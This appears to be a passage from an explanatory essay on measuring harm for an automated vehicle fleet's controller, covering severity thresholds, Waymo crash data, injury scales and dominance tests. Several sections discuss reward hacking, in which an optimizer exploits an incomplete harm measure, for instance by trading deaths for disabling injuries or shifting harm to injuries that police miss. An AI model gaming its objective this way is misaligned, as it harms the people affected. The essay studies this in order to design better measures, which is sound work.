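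These results concern which measures exist, not how likely a designer is to end up with a bad one. Cross and colleagues note that this likelihood would depend on how probable the different proxies are, which their model leaves open. A designer who chooses weights carefully is less likely to be wildly wrong than one who picks them at random. Still, the first row of the table counts a disabling injury as a twentieth of a death and the second counts it as a fifth, and reasonable people could disagree by that much.

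### Measures that never reverse the right ranking

An imperfect measure would be safe if it never ranked two policies in the wrong order. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two measures *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, and *unhackable* otherwise. An imperfect measure can meet this condition and still treat two policies as equal when one is better.

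Skalse and colleagues' first example is a robot that cleans a house with three rooms, all equally worth cleaning. If its reward covers only the attic and the bedroom, the reward never ranks a worse job above a better one. If the reward covers only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. Their rough lesson is that omissions are fine as long as the omitted things together matter less than any single thing the measure includes.

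Minor injuries fail this test for the fleet. At the weights of 0.2 and 0.01, the 900 minor injuries under policy C count as much as 9 deaths. If the company drops minor injuries from its measure because each one is trivial, C scores 15 and B scores 15.2, so the controller chooses C. If the company includes them, C scores 24 and B scores 19.1.

Even a measure that counts only disabling injuries would pass on these four policies. The right ranking, from best to worst, is B, the current policy, C and then A, with 36, 40, 40 and 90 disabling injuries respectively. The measure ties the current policy with C, but it puts no pair in the wrong order.

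That safety disappears once the controller can blend policies. Suppose it runs C for 90% of the year and B for the other 10%. The blend causes 39.6 disabling injuries, so it scores better on the measure than the current policy, which causes 40. But the blend's full score is about 23.5, compared with 22 for the current policy.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Their theorem covers environments with a finite number of states and actions, where the reward depends only on the current state and action. It applies to any set of policies that contains an *open set*, which roughly means that some policy in the set can vary slightly in every direction without leaving it. If two measures are unhackable on such a set, and neither gives every policy the same score, they must rank all the policies identically. So the only safe measures are those that rank the policies exactly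 as the right one does, and those that are useless because they score every policy the same. Considering only near-optimal policies doesn't help, because those sets contain open sets too.

The result is the opposite for a finite list of policies. However complicated the right measure is, some other measure is unhackable with respect to it without being constant or agreeing with it completely. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds that the policies must not all lie on a single line when plotted by how often they take each action in each state, a condition missing from the original theorem. Along such a line, every measure that isn't constant improves steadily in one direction, so two of them either agree completely or conflict.

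So a controller that picks from a short list might be safe with some incomplete measures, but not all. Counting only deaths reverses the order of several pairs even on the list of four. The negative result applies to a controller that can set any speed on any road. Such a controller could also go wrong with a perfect harm measure if it predicts crashes badly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a similar result for errors in a system's model of the world, and finds that even a finite list of policies doesn't guarantee that a safe imperfect model exists.

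Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that unhackability is a very demanding standard. A measure is hackable if it reverses the ranking of just one pair of policies, even if the two are almost equally good or the optimizer would never come across them. They write that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking". Their theorem is therefore a good reason not to assume that an incomplete measure is safe, but it doesn't estimate how much harm the measure will cause.

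### Rewarding only measurable work

The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) reached a related conclusion decades earlier in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, which considers an employee with several tasks, some of them hard to measure. In one example, a teacher's pay depends on test scores. The tests cover basic skills, so the teacher may spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests miss.

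Suppose a safety manager can work on preventing deaths, which the company measures, or on preventing disabling injuries, which it doesn't. The best bonus for preventing deaths is proportional to

$$B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

where $B_1$ is the value of a little more work on deaths and $B_2$ is the value of a little more work on disabling injuries. $C_{22}$ is how quickly work on disabling injuries becomes harder as the manager does more of it, and $C_{12}$ is how much harder it becomes when the manager does more work on deaths. If the two tasks compete for the manager's time, $C_{12}$ is positive and the best bonus is smaller. If work on one makes the other easier, $C_{12}$ is negative and the best bonus is larger.

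Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that paying no bonus is sometimes best. In their example, a client can easily check when a building contractor finishes, but not the contractor's care and attention to detail. They assume that the job is worthless without that care, that an hour of either kind of work is equally tiring, and that the contractor is happy to do some work without a bonus. Any bonus for speed would then lead the contractor to put every hour into speed. With a fixed fee, the contractor has no reason to favour either task and is willing to divide the time as the client asks.

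*Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's (2016) Nobel lecture, also covers measures that include the wrong things or weight them wrongly. If a measure rewards two activities equally but only one is valuable, the employer should weaken the reward, because a strong one pays for a lot of worthless effort. Holmström cites the BP oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico as a possible example, in which pressure for measurable exploration results probably compromised safety.

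This advice is hard to apply directly to software. A salaried manager will usually do a reasonable job without a bonus, but a route planner needs an objective to plan routes at all. Weakening the reward may not work either, because halving every score in the fleet's table leaves the ranking unchanged, so an optimizer that searches for the best score will make the same choice. The closest equivalent is to limit how hard the system optimizes or how far it may depart from current practice, and several of these researchers suggest remedies of this kind.

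### Whether deaths and injuries trade off

All these results matter only where harms trade off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that every pair of attributes trades off at every point, but many road safety measures reduce every harm at once. Without policies A and C, the fleet would choose between its current policy and B, and the Pareto frontier would have only one point. Any choice of weights would then lead to the right choice of policy, even if the measure counted only deaths.

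Leaving harms out of the score does little damage in such cases, and rewarding the fall in deaths more strongly may even be sensible, as in the case where Holmstrom and Milgrom find that a larger bonus is best. This is one reason road safety agencies could rely on death counts for so long without an obvious disaster.

Years of figures in which deaths and injuries fell together are weaker evidence about a powerful optimizer. A controller designed to minimize deaths will cut speeds if that is the easiest way to do it, and injuries will fall as well. Once it has taken all the precautions that reduce both, any further reduction in deaths has to come from something else, possibly a policy like A. The past figures would not show whether such a policy was available, so an engineer would have to look for one among the routes, speeds and braking rules that the controller could choose.

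The model assumes that accepting more disabling injuries always makes it possible to prevent more deaths, but deaths can't fall below zero. If a deaths-only controller reached zero deaths while disabling 60 people a year, it would gain nothing by disabling a sixty-first or by sparing any of the 60.

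## Counting harms above a severity threshold

A designer who doesn't trust anyone's weights can draw a line at some level of severity and count everyone who suffers that level of harm or worse. The result is a *threshold count*. A count of deaths is a threshold count with the line as high as it will go, and road agencies also count people killed or seriously injured, or everyone hurt at all. For the fleet, the three possible lines give these scores:

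| Policy | Deaths | Deaths and disabling injuries | All casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 10 | 50 | 450 |
| A | 4 | 94 | 494 |
| B | 8 | 44 | 434 |
| C | 7 | 47 | 947 |

The controller picks A when the severity threshold is set at death, and B when it is set at either of the lower levels.

But a threshold count is still a weighted sum, in which every weight is 0 or 1. Harms below the line have a weight of 0. If the line is at disabling injury, C scores 47 against the current policy's 50, and it would still have the better score with 50,000 minor injuries instead of 900. Harms above the line all have a weight of 1, so the controller can swap one for another without changing the score. A company that adopted this measure to stop its controller from preventing deaths by causing disabling injuries could end up with a controller that does the reverse. For example, a policy with 45 deaths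 and no disabling injuries would score 45, and the controller would choose it over the current policy even though it kills 35 more people.

### Where police and hospitals draw the line

Police officers in the United States rate the injuries of everyone in a crash on a five-step scale called KABCO, after its codes. *Model Minimum Uniform Crash Criteria (MMUCC), 4th Edition Definitions* sets them out:

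- *K*: death within 30 days of the crash.
- *A*: a suspected serious injury, such as a broken arm or leg, a crush injury, extensive burns, unconsciousness when taken from the scene, or paralysis.
- *B*: a minor injury that is evident at the scene, such as a bruise or a small cut.
- *C*: a possible injury, such as a limp, nausea, a complaint of pain or a momentary loss of consciousness.
- *O*: no apparent injury.

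According to the Federal Highway Administration's page *The National Definition For Serious Injuries MMUCC 4th Edition*, federal rules make this definition of an A injury the single national standard for states' reports of serious injuries. The usual threshold count covers everyone with a K or an A. It counts a broken arm the same as paralysis, and it leaves out someone who blacked out briefly, even if they turn out to have a brain injury.

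Hospitals can use diagnoses to determine which casualties meet the severity threshold. The Abbreviated Injury Scale grades each injury from 1 (minor) to 6 (untreatable), and a casualty's *MAIS* is the highest grade among their injuries. A casualty with a MAIS of 3 ("serious") or higher is classified as *MAIS3+*.

The two thresholds pick out quite different people. In *KABCO-to-MAIS Translators*, a report for NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, Wang (2023) estimated that only about 32% of people with an A code survive with an injury of grade 3 or higher, while about 37% have a minor injury or none. Police also miss many serious injuries. Wang estimated that about 274,000 vehicle occupants survived with an injury of grade 3 or higher in crashes from 2017 to 2019 after which at least one vehicle needed towing. Only about 130,000 of them had an A code. Another 137,000 had a B or a C, so a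 count of K and A codes would have missed them.

Police and hospital totals for severe harm can still look similar. Carolina Center for Health Informatics' *Law Enforcement-Based Injury Severity Rating for Injured Pedestrians* (2019) linked police and hospital records for 810 pedestrians hit by vehicles in North Carolina. Among those with both ratings, police rated 14% as killed (K) or seriously injured (A), and 12% were MAIS3+. But 11% of the pedestrians whom police rated as having minor injuries had a traumatic brain injury, as did 4% of those who seemed unhurt.

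Errors that cancel out may not matter much for tracking a national trend, but they matter more if something is optimizing the count. A controller that replaced broken legs with concussions would improve its KABCO score, because a broken leg is obvious at the roadside and a concussion often isn't.

### Waymo's crash record

The richest public data on an automated fleet come from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. By the end of June 2026 its vehicles had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares them with human drivers on three main outcomes:

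| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse (A or K) | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The percentages imply about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. They also imply about 183 crashes with any injury, where human drivers would have had about 1,024.

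The benchmark uses police crash records and mileage estimates from the same areas for passenger vehicles, excluding freeways. Waymo adjusts it to match the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because crash rates vary between neighbourhoods. Waymo also raises the human rate for crashes with any injury, since an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. It doesn't adjust the other two outcomes for underreporting, so the benchmark probably understates the human rates for those.

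Every crash with a serious injury is also a crash with an injury, so subtracting the first count from the second gives the number of crashes with only less serious injuries. Waymo had about 180 of these, compared with 966 in the benchmark, or 81% fewer. If the vehicles had merely turned serious crashes into milder ones, this number would have been higher than the benchmark, which we couldn't have checked from the serious-injury count alone.

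Waymo gives a related reason for including deaths in its serious category. If a software change caused many deaths but very few serious injuries, a count of serious injuries alone would make the change look safe. Counting every harm at or above a severity level prevents this error, which is the reverse of the one a deaths-only measure creates.

The airbag count adds a check that doesn't depend on a police officer's opinion of an injury, so it is harder to improve by relabelling injuries. It isn't strictly a measure of harm, because an airbag can go off without anyone being hurt.

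Waymo's data show no sign of harm shifting from people in cars to cyclists, as it might under policy A. Crashes that injure pedestrians are 93% below the benchmark, and those that injure cyclists are 86% below it. The data faintly resemble policy C, in which vehicles brake early and hard. Front-to-rear collisions make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, but only about a sixth of the benchmark's. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 of the more serious Waymo crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that in 48 of them another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind. When Waymo's vehicles made mistakes, they were almost always too cautious. Even so, front-to-rear injury crashes were 48% below the benchmark, so the extra caution doesn't seem to have increased even this type of crash overall.

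There are several things that these counts leave out:

- *The number of people.* Waymo counts vehicles in crashes, classified by the worst injury in each crash. A crash that paralyses four people therefore counts the same as one that breaks one person's arm. Waymo explains that the federal crash reports it uses don't give the number of people hurt at each level.
- *Some serious injuries, possibly.* Waymo requests a police report only if the federal report lists the crash as serious or fatal. If the federal report said "moderate" and the police gave someone an A, the crash would apparently stay out of the serious category. The human benchmark has no such first step.
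- *Crashes without contact.* The comparison includes only crashes in which something touched the Waymo. Understanding AI describes a Waymo that took a wrong turn onto a freeway in October 2025 and stopped in a traffic lane. An SUV tried to get around it and hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Police records also leave out vehicles that nobody touched, so the comparison is fair, but the Waymo's part in the crash still goes uncounted.
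- *Harm that isn't a crash.* Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* mentions Waymos that blocked emergency vehicles, for instance.

### What the record shows about deaths

Waymo doesn't report deaths as a separate outcome, and says it hasn't driven far enough for a difference in fatal crashes to be statistically significant. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), an earlier study of 56.7 million miles, used the same three kinds of outcome partly because they were testable at that mileage. This problem is common with severity thresholds because the worst harms are usually the rarest. Lowering the threshold makes the count more reliable but includes less serious harms.

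*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), compared Waymo with human drivers using crashes from 2021 to 2024. Automated vehicle companies had to report even trivial bumps, but human drivers often don't report real crashes. So the researchers read the descriptions of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Only 22% met this threshold, even counting the "maybes".

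Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same cities, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. The judgements were subjective, but Waymo found almost the same reduction in injury crashes using a different method. The reports didn't give the severity of seven Waymo crashes, but even if all seven had injured someone, the injury rate would still have been about 72% lower.

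Part of the difference arises because about half of the Waymos that crashed were empty, so they had no passengers to injure. Teoh and colleagues call this a statistical bias, but add that it may also be a real benefit to the population, unless the extra traffic from empty taxis cancels it out. The results also varied by city. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a reduction of 76% in Phoenix, 35% in San Francisco, and a slight increase in Austin, where there were few crashes to analyze.

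None of the Waymo crashes in the study was fatal, but Waymo drove too few miles for this to be strong evidence that its cars are less deadly than human drivers. The human drivers had 4,895 fatal crash involvements in about 222 billion miles, or 0.022 per million miles. At that rate, a fleet would average 1.1 fatal crashes over 50 million miles and have a one-in-three chance of having none.

Waymo has now driven more than five times as far, and at least one person has died. Understanding AI reports that in September 2025 a motorcyclist hit a turning Waymo from behind, landed in the path of another car and died in hospital. At the human rate above, we'd expect about 6 fatal crashes in 271 million miles. Waymo's serious category includes deaths, so unless a police report is missing, no more than about 3 of its crashes were fatal. A fleet that averaged 6 would have 3 or fewer about 15% of the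 time, so the evidence is encouraging but not conclusive. The human rate also comes from earlier years and a different mix of streets. In *High-resolution urban fatal crash rate benchmarks for automated driving system assessment*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues provide benchmarks for the 50 most populous American urban areas, which should allow a better comparison.

So if very few crashes involve a death or a serious injury, there can't be many of either, even when nobody publishes deaths separately. But a high combined count doesn't show how many people died. Someone who knew only that policy A killed or disabled 94 people wouldn't know whether it had killed 4 or 90.

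IIHS wants better data before driverless fleets grow much larger. Its president, David Harkey, said the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". Teoh and colleagues recommend that companies report their mileage and that the federal reports use KABCO codes, because the reports' current categories, from "minor" to "fatal", don't exactly match the police codes.

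### A route planner built on one threshold

An autonomous vehicle has to estimate harm before it decides where to steer. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) bases this estimate on MAIS3+. Its planner generates many possible paths for the next few moments. For each path, it estimates the probability $p$ that each road user will be in a collision and the harm $H$ that the collision would do.

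The harm estimate starts with how abruptly the collision would change a road user's velocity. If road user A collides with B, the change depends on their masses and their relative speed $r$:

$$\Delta v = \frac{r}{1 + m_A/m_B}, \qquad r^2 = s_A^2 + s_B^2 - 2\,s_A s_B\cos\alpha$$

Here $m$ is mass, $s$ is speed and $\alpha$ is the angle between their directions of travel. The change is larger if B is much heavier than A, which is one reason why a cyclist comes off worse than a truck. The planner then turns this into a number between 0 and 1:

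$$H = \frac{e^{z}}{1 + e^{z}}, \qquad z = b\,\Delta v + a - c$$

This is a logistic curve, which stays near 0 for gentle impacts, then climbs steeply and levels off near 1. The researchers fitted the constants to American crash data so that $H$ approximates the probability of a MAIS3+ injury, with separate fits for vehicle occupants and for unprotected people such as pedestrians. The term $a$ depends on which part of the vehicle takes the impact.

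Each person's risk is $p$ times $H$, at whatever moment on the path that product is highest. The planner combines these risks using several principles:

- *Average risk.* It prefers paths with a low mean risk across all road users.
- *Equality.* It penalises differences in risk between one person and another.
- *Worst case.* It penalises the largest $H$ that anyone might suffer, however unlikely the collision.
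- *Responsibility.* It gives somewhat less weight to risks borne by people who created them, for example by breaking traffic rules.
- *Maximum acceptable risk.* It rejects any path that puts someone above a fixed limit, unless every available path does.

The average, equality and worst-case terms add up to a cost, which the responsibility term reduces. The planner also factors in comfort and travel time when an acceptable path exists.

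Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately decline to say whether death is worse than a lifelong disabling injury, but the planner still has to compare the two. Suppose one collision has a 25% chance of causing death and a 5% chance of causing a disabling but non-fatal MAIS3+ injury, while another has a 5% chance of causing death and a 25% chance of causing such an injury. Both have an $H$ of 0.3, so the planner treats them as equally bad, which gives a death the same weight as a disabling injury. The worst-case term doesn't fix this, because it uses the same $H$. It protects the person most likely to suffer a serious injury, who may not be the person most likely to die.

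This probably causes little trouble within a single type of collision, since a faster impact makes both death and disability more likely, so a planner that reduces one also reduces the other. It becomes a problem when the planner must choose between types of collision, such as hitting a wall or hitting a cyclist, because the same $H$ can represent different mixes of deaths and disabilities.

The researchers tested the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, giving equal weight to every principle except responsibility, which they left out. They compared it with a selfish planner that considered only the risk to its own vehicle. The highest risks to other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, were lower with the ethical planner, and the highest risks to its own vehicle were similar. In the simulated crashes, pedestrians and cyclists suffered about as much total harm under both planners,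 although there were few crashes to compare. We can't tell from this test whether the planner traded deaths against disabling injuries, because the researchers also scored the crashes with $H$.

Later systems such as *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* and *EPSM* also reduce harm to a single number. EPSM starts from separate chances of injury and death, so a designer could weight them differently, but someone would have to choose the weights.

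### Thresholds in AI law

Lawmakers also use thresholds to decide which AI harms are serious enough to need special attention. California's SB 53, which covers developers of the most capable models, defines a catastrophic risk partly by whether a model could contribute to the "death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" or more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. In either case, the model must play one of a few listed roles, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon.

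New York's legislature set a higher threshold than California's when it passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version defined critical harm as the "death or serious injury of one hundred or more people", or at least $1 billion in damage. Later amendments brought the law much closer to California's. The EU AI Act's threshold is a single victim, because its definition of a "serious incident" includes "the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health".

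All three definitions count deaths and serious injuries alike. This is mostly an advantage in a legal trigger, because a developer can't escape its duties by having a product that maims people instead of killing them. But such a definition would be a poor objective for an optimizer, since California's would count an incident that seriously injures 51 people but not one that kills 50.

California's threshold for catastrophic risk also requires the harm to come from a "single incident". Policy A kills or disables 94 people a year, but in many separate crashes, so it would never reach that threshold even if the fleet's controller were a model of the kind the law covers. Under SB 53, a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes "death or bodily injury", with no minimum number of victims. This lower threshold suits a law meant to get incidents reported early,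 while the threshold of 50 is meant for disasters.

### A comparison that needs no weights

Using several threshold counts at once turns out to be much more powerful than using any one of them. Suppose there are $n$ levels of severity, from the mildest (1) to death ($n$). Let $x_k$ be the number of people harmed at level $k$, and $w_k$ the weight of that level. The *cumulative count* $N_k$ is the number of people harmed at level $k$ or worse, which is simply a threshold count with the line at $k$. If we set $w_0 = 0$, then

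$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k\,x_k \;=\; \sum_{k=1}^{n} (w_k - w_{k-1})\,N_k$$

To see why, think of each weight as a staircase. With weights of 0.01 for a minor injury, 0.2 for a disabling injury and 1 for a death, the steps are 0.01, 0.19 and 0.8. Someone with a minor injury climbs the first step. Someone with a disabling injury climbs two, which add up to 0.2, and someone who dies climbs all three. The left side of the equation adds up the heights that people reach. The right side goes step by step, multiplying the height of each step by the number of people who climb it. For the current policy, the right side is

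$$0.01 \times 450 + 0.19 \times 50 + 0.8 \times 10 = 22$$

which is the same score as before.

Suppose only that a worse injury never has a lower weight than a milder one, and that no weight is negative. Then no step has a negative height. If each of policy X's cumulative counts is no higher than policy Y's, each term on the right is no higher for X, so X's total can't be higher either, and X is at least as good as Y under any weights that meet these two conditions.

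The converse is also true. If X has a higher cumulative count than Y at some level $j$, then a weight of 0 for every level below $j$ and 1 for every level from $j$ upwards obeys the rule and makes X score worse. So X is at least as good as Y under every permitted set of weights exactly when none of its cumulative counts is higher than Y's at the same level. If at least one is lower, X *dominates* Y. Economists use a closely related test, first-order stochastic dominance, to compare gambles without knowing how much someone values money.

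The table at the start of this discussion gives the cumulative counts for the fleet. B has 8 deaths, 44 deaths and disabling injuries, and 434 casualties, compared with 10, 50 and 450 under the current policy. Every count is lower, so B dominates the current policy. A has fewer deaths but fails on the other two counts. C is lower on the first two counts but fails on total casualties.

A company could use this as a filter, allowing its controller to choose only policies that dominate the current one. In this example, the controller would reject A and allow only B, even if nobody had agreed on how many disabling injuries equal a death. It could still minimise deaths among the policies that pass.

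The test can reach a verdict in cases where a simple comparison of each type of harm can't. In the craniectomy trial, surgery led to fewer deaths but more vegetative patients and more severely disabled ones, so neither treatment was better on every line. The cumulative counts all favour surgery:

| Outcome after a year | Surgery | Medical treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Dead | 30.4% | 52.0% |
| Dead or vegetative | 36.6% | 53.7% |
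| Dead, vegetative or severely disabled | 68.0% | 71.6% |

Surgery does better on these figures under any weights that rise from severe disability to a vegetative state to death, though the last difference is small enough that it could be due to chance.

Because the test avoids weights, it often can't rank one policy against another. Of the six possible pairs among the four policies, it ranks only B against the current policy. C averts 3 deaths a year but adds 500 minor injuries, or about 167 for each death averted. Many people would accept 167 sore necks to save a life, but the test, used as a filter, would reject C because someone could in principle give a sore neck the same weight as a death. A company that used only this filter would turn down some good policies and stay with the current one.

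Adding severity levels makes the dominance test settle fewer comparisons. Each new level adds a cumulative count that must be no higher for B than for A, so it can break a dominance relation but never create one. With fewer levels, the test settles more comparisons but can miss a shift toward worse injuries within a level. If "disabling injury" covers both a lost finger and total paralysis, B could pass the test while replacing lost fingers with paralysis.

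The test also requires agreement on the order of severity. For the fleet, people must accept that death is at least as bad as a disabling injury, which not everyone does in every case. If a patient thinks a vegetative state is worse than death, the top line of the trial's table should count only vegetative patients. The surgical group had more of them, so surgery no longer dominates for that patient.

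## Injury scales and the weights put on them

The dominance test can't rank policy A against policy B, so a company that wants a ranking needs weights. Transport agencies usually grade injuries on a severity scale and then give each grade a weight.

For the fleet, the answer depends on the weight of a disabling injury, which we can call $w$. If a minor injury has a weight of 0.005, the scores are:

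- Current policy: $12 + 40w$
- Policy A: $6 + 90w$
- Policy B: $9.95 + 36w$
- Policy C: $11.5 + 40w$

As before, A scores better than the current policy if $w$ is below 0.12. It scores better than B if $54w < 3.95$, or $w$ is below about 0.073. B always scores better than C and the current policy, so the controller picks A when $w$ is below about 0.073 and B when it is above. A slightly different weight for minor injuries would barely move these break-even points, because A has the same number of minor injuries as the current policy and only ten more than B.

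### How hospitals grade a casualty

The MAIS3+ count is based on the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS), which grades injuries as minor (1), moderate (2), serious (3), severe (4), critical (5) or unsurvivable (6). Each injury has a code whose last digit, after the point, is its grade. For example, Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *Spleen Injury Grading Scale* (2020) gives a shattered spleen the code 544228.5. According to Wikipedia's *Abbreviated Injury Scale*, the first digit stands for the body region (here the abdomen) and the second for the type of structure (an organ). The next four identify the spleen and the kind of damage.

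Here are three injuries that people can survive:

| Injury | Code | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Tear or rupture of the sclera, the white of the eye | 241200.2 | 2 |
| Complete tearing away of the nerves that serve one arm | 630226.3 | 3 |
| Shattered spleen | 544228.5 | 5 |

Suppose a motorcyclist has the first two injuries and some grade 1 scrapes. The MAIS is the highest grade, so it is 3. The *Injury Severity Score* (ISS) takes the worst grade in each of the three most injured body regions, squares them and adds them up. The nerve injury counts as a neck injury, the eye is part of the face, and the scrapes belong to the skin, so the score is

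$$3^2 + 2^2 + 1^2 = 14$$

Now suppose a car passenger has only a shattered spleen. The passenger's MAIS is 5 and the ISS is 25. *Ocular injuries among patients with major trauma in England and Wales* (Bashir, Bouamra and colleagues, 2024) follows the convention that an ISS of 16 or more is major trauma, so the passenger qualifies and the motorcyclist doesn't. But the passenger may live a fairly normal life after surgeons remove the spleen, while the motorcyclist may be blind in one eye and unable to use one arm.

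Both scores also leave out some injuries. The motorcyclist's MAIS would still be 3 without the eye injury. The ISS counts the eye injury, but a second grade 2 injury to the face would add nothing, because only the worst injury in each region counts. The *New Injury Severity Score* uses the three worst injuries wherever they are, so the second facial injury would raise it from 14 to 17, but it would still leave out a fourth injury. These scores help doctors compare patients, but an optimizer that used one of them as its harm measure could injure a badly hurt person further without increasing the measured harm.

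### Threat to life and lasting loss

The designers of the AIS meant its grades to reflect more than the risk of death. Researchers have known since the 1970s that the grades nonetheless lean towards that risk, as Palmer, Cameron and Gabbe (2017) explain in *A review of the revised Functional Capacity Index as a predictor*.

*Functional Outcomes at 6 and 12 Months Post-Injury* followed about 600 patients who left two Norwegian trauma centres alive. After a year, half still had a disability. Patients with a chest injury of grade 3 or higher tended to function better than the others. A plausible explanation is that chest injuries can kill but often heal well in survivors, so survivors with a high chest grade may recover better than trauma centre patients with other injuries.

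The AIS can also leave out a disabling injury because of when and how doctors record it. Bashir and colleagues note that doctors often miss eye injuries in badly hurt patients, because they look for threats to life first and the patient may be unconscious. MTQIP's *AIS 2005/2008 Update Dictionary* (2019), which clarifies the rules for injury coders, limits "amputation" to limbs lost through the injury itself. If surgeons remove a crushed leg a week later, the patient doesn't get an amputation code.

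Some researchers use scales for particular body parts. *FASS is a Better Predictor of Poor Outcome* studied British service personnel whose lower legs were injured when explosives went off under their vehicles. A score designed for the foot and ankle predicted amputation and lasting problems better than the AIS did. But a fleet controller needs to compare injuries to different parts of the body, which a foot score can't do.

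### Scales built to predict disability

The *Functional Capacity Index* (FCI) is meant to predict how well someone will function a year after an injury. Its developers divided function into ten dimensions, such as walking, and described several levels of ability within each. A panel of experts estimated the most likely level in every dimension at twelve months for each AIS code. Another group, which included trauma staff, patients, office workers, manual workers and students, supplied the weights that combine these estimates into a single score.

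The 2008 AIS dictionary includes a revised version of the FCI with five levels, from 1 (the worst outcome) to 5 (the best). *Cervical Spine* (2008), a chapter that lists both AIS and FCI grades, gives the motorcyclist's arm injury an FCI of 1. The injury is only a 3 on the AIS, so the FCI reflects its terrible outcome better than the AIS does.

The index hasn't predicted patients' outcomes well. Palmer and colleagues describe a test of the original version that found almost no agreement between predicted and actual function, with a kappa of 0.05 (0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement). A later test of the revised version found a correlation of only 0.24 with patients' own reports of their physical health, though the test's methods had several weaknesses.

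The most useful test, which is much larger, is *Comparison of revised Functional Capacity Index scores with Abbreviated Injury Scale 2008* (Palmer, Cameron and Gabbe, 2019). It used records of 20,813 adults in the Australian state of Victoria who were alive a year after a severe injury. It started with a model based only on age and sex, then added one measure of injury at a time. The figures below come from the two-thirds of patients whose records were used to build the models. Each figure is how often a model would correctly tell apart a patient who had the outcome and one who didn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

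| Information used | Living independently | Back at work |
|---|---|---|
| Age and sex | 0.762 | 0.527 |
| Plus number of injuries | 0.769 | 0.632 |
| Plus MAIS | 0.779 | 0.601 |
| Plus ISS | 0.781 | 0.627 |
| Plus worst FCI | 0.779 | 0.637 |

The FCI predicted independent living no better than the MAIS did. It was better than the MAIS at predicting a return to work, but only slightly better than a count of the injuries. Combining the FCI levels of up to three injuries helped slightly, raising the figures to at most 0.785 and 0.650. No measure was best for every outcome, and none predicted pain or anxiety well.

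This is partly because the FCI assumes that a patient is aged 18 to 34, was healthy before the injury, received good care and has only one injury, but only about 17% of the Victorian patients had a single injury that wasn't superficial. Recovery also depends on many things besides anatomy.

Random errors in predicting individual recoveries might not matter for a fleet, because they would tend to cancel out over many casualties, but some of the FCI's errors are systematic. In the studies that Palmer and colleagues reviewed in 2017, the original index underestimated the effects of some foot and ankle injuries and overestimated those of a broken thigh bone. A controller that minimised the harm predicted by the FCI could therefore favour crashes that injure feet.

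An older alternative, the Injury Impairment Scale, also relies on expert opinion. *The burden of road traffic accidents in a French Departement* explains that 35 experts agreed on its scores, which run from 0 for no impairment after a year to 6 for the maximum, and that it covers pain and appearance as well as movement, thinking and the senses. When researchers applied this scale and the FCI to the same crash data, the FCI predicted lasting loss in fewer people. The researchers had no follow-up data, so they couldn't tell which scale was right. A company with its own casualties would do better to contact them after a year than to trust either prediction.

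### How American agencies weight injuries

Researchers have weighted graded injuries since at least 1982, when the American crash researcher A. C. Malliaris and colleagues proposed a measure called Harm. They multiplied the number of injuries at each AIS grade by an average cost for that grade, then added up the results. This is the weighted sum from the fleet example, measured in money instead of deaths.

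The US Department of Transportation now starts from the *value of a statistical life* (VSL), which it sets at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. This means that if 100,000 people would each pay $142 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death.

Preventing an injury is worth a fraction of the VSL. The fractions come from guidance by the US Department of Transportation (2011), which cites a 2010 study of *quality-adjusted life years*, a unit that counts a year in poor health as less than a full year. The FAA, which regulates American aviation, explains that each fraction represents the quality and length of life lost through an injury typical of its grade. (Disability weights, which health economists use, rate a person's condition instead of the original injury.)

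| AIS grade | Fraction of the VSL | Value at $14.2 million | Injuries equal to one death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | $43,000 | 333 |
| 2 | 0.047 | $667,000 | 21 |
| 3 | 0.105 | $1.5 million | 9.5 |
| 4 | 0.266 | $3.8 million | 3.8 |
| 5 | 0.593 | $8.4 million | 1.7 |

*Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration Crash Cost Methodology 2025* still uses the same fractions for grades 2 to 5. The VSL has risen from $9.1 million since 2012, but this has not changed the exchange rates, because the value of every injury rises in proportion. The methodology also adds medical bills, lost productivity and legal costs, so its full cost for a crash depends on more than the fractions.

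An earlier federal analysis, *Value of Statistical Life 2009 Dollars*, had somewhat different weights, such as 0.081 at grade 3 and 0.668 at grade 5. These weights included economic costs.

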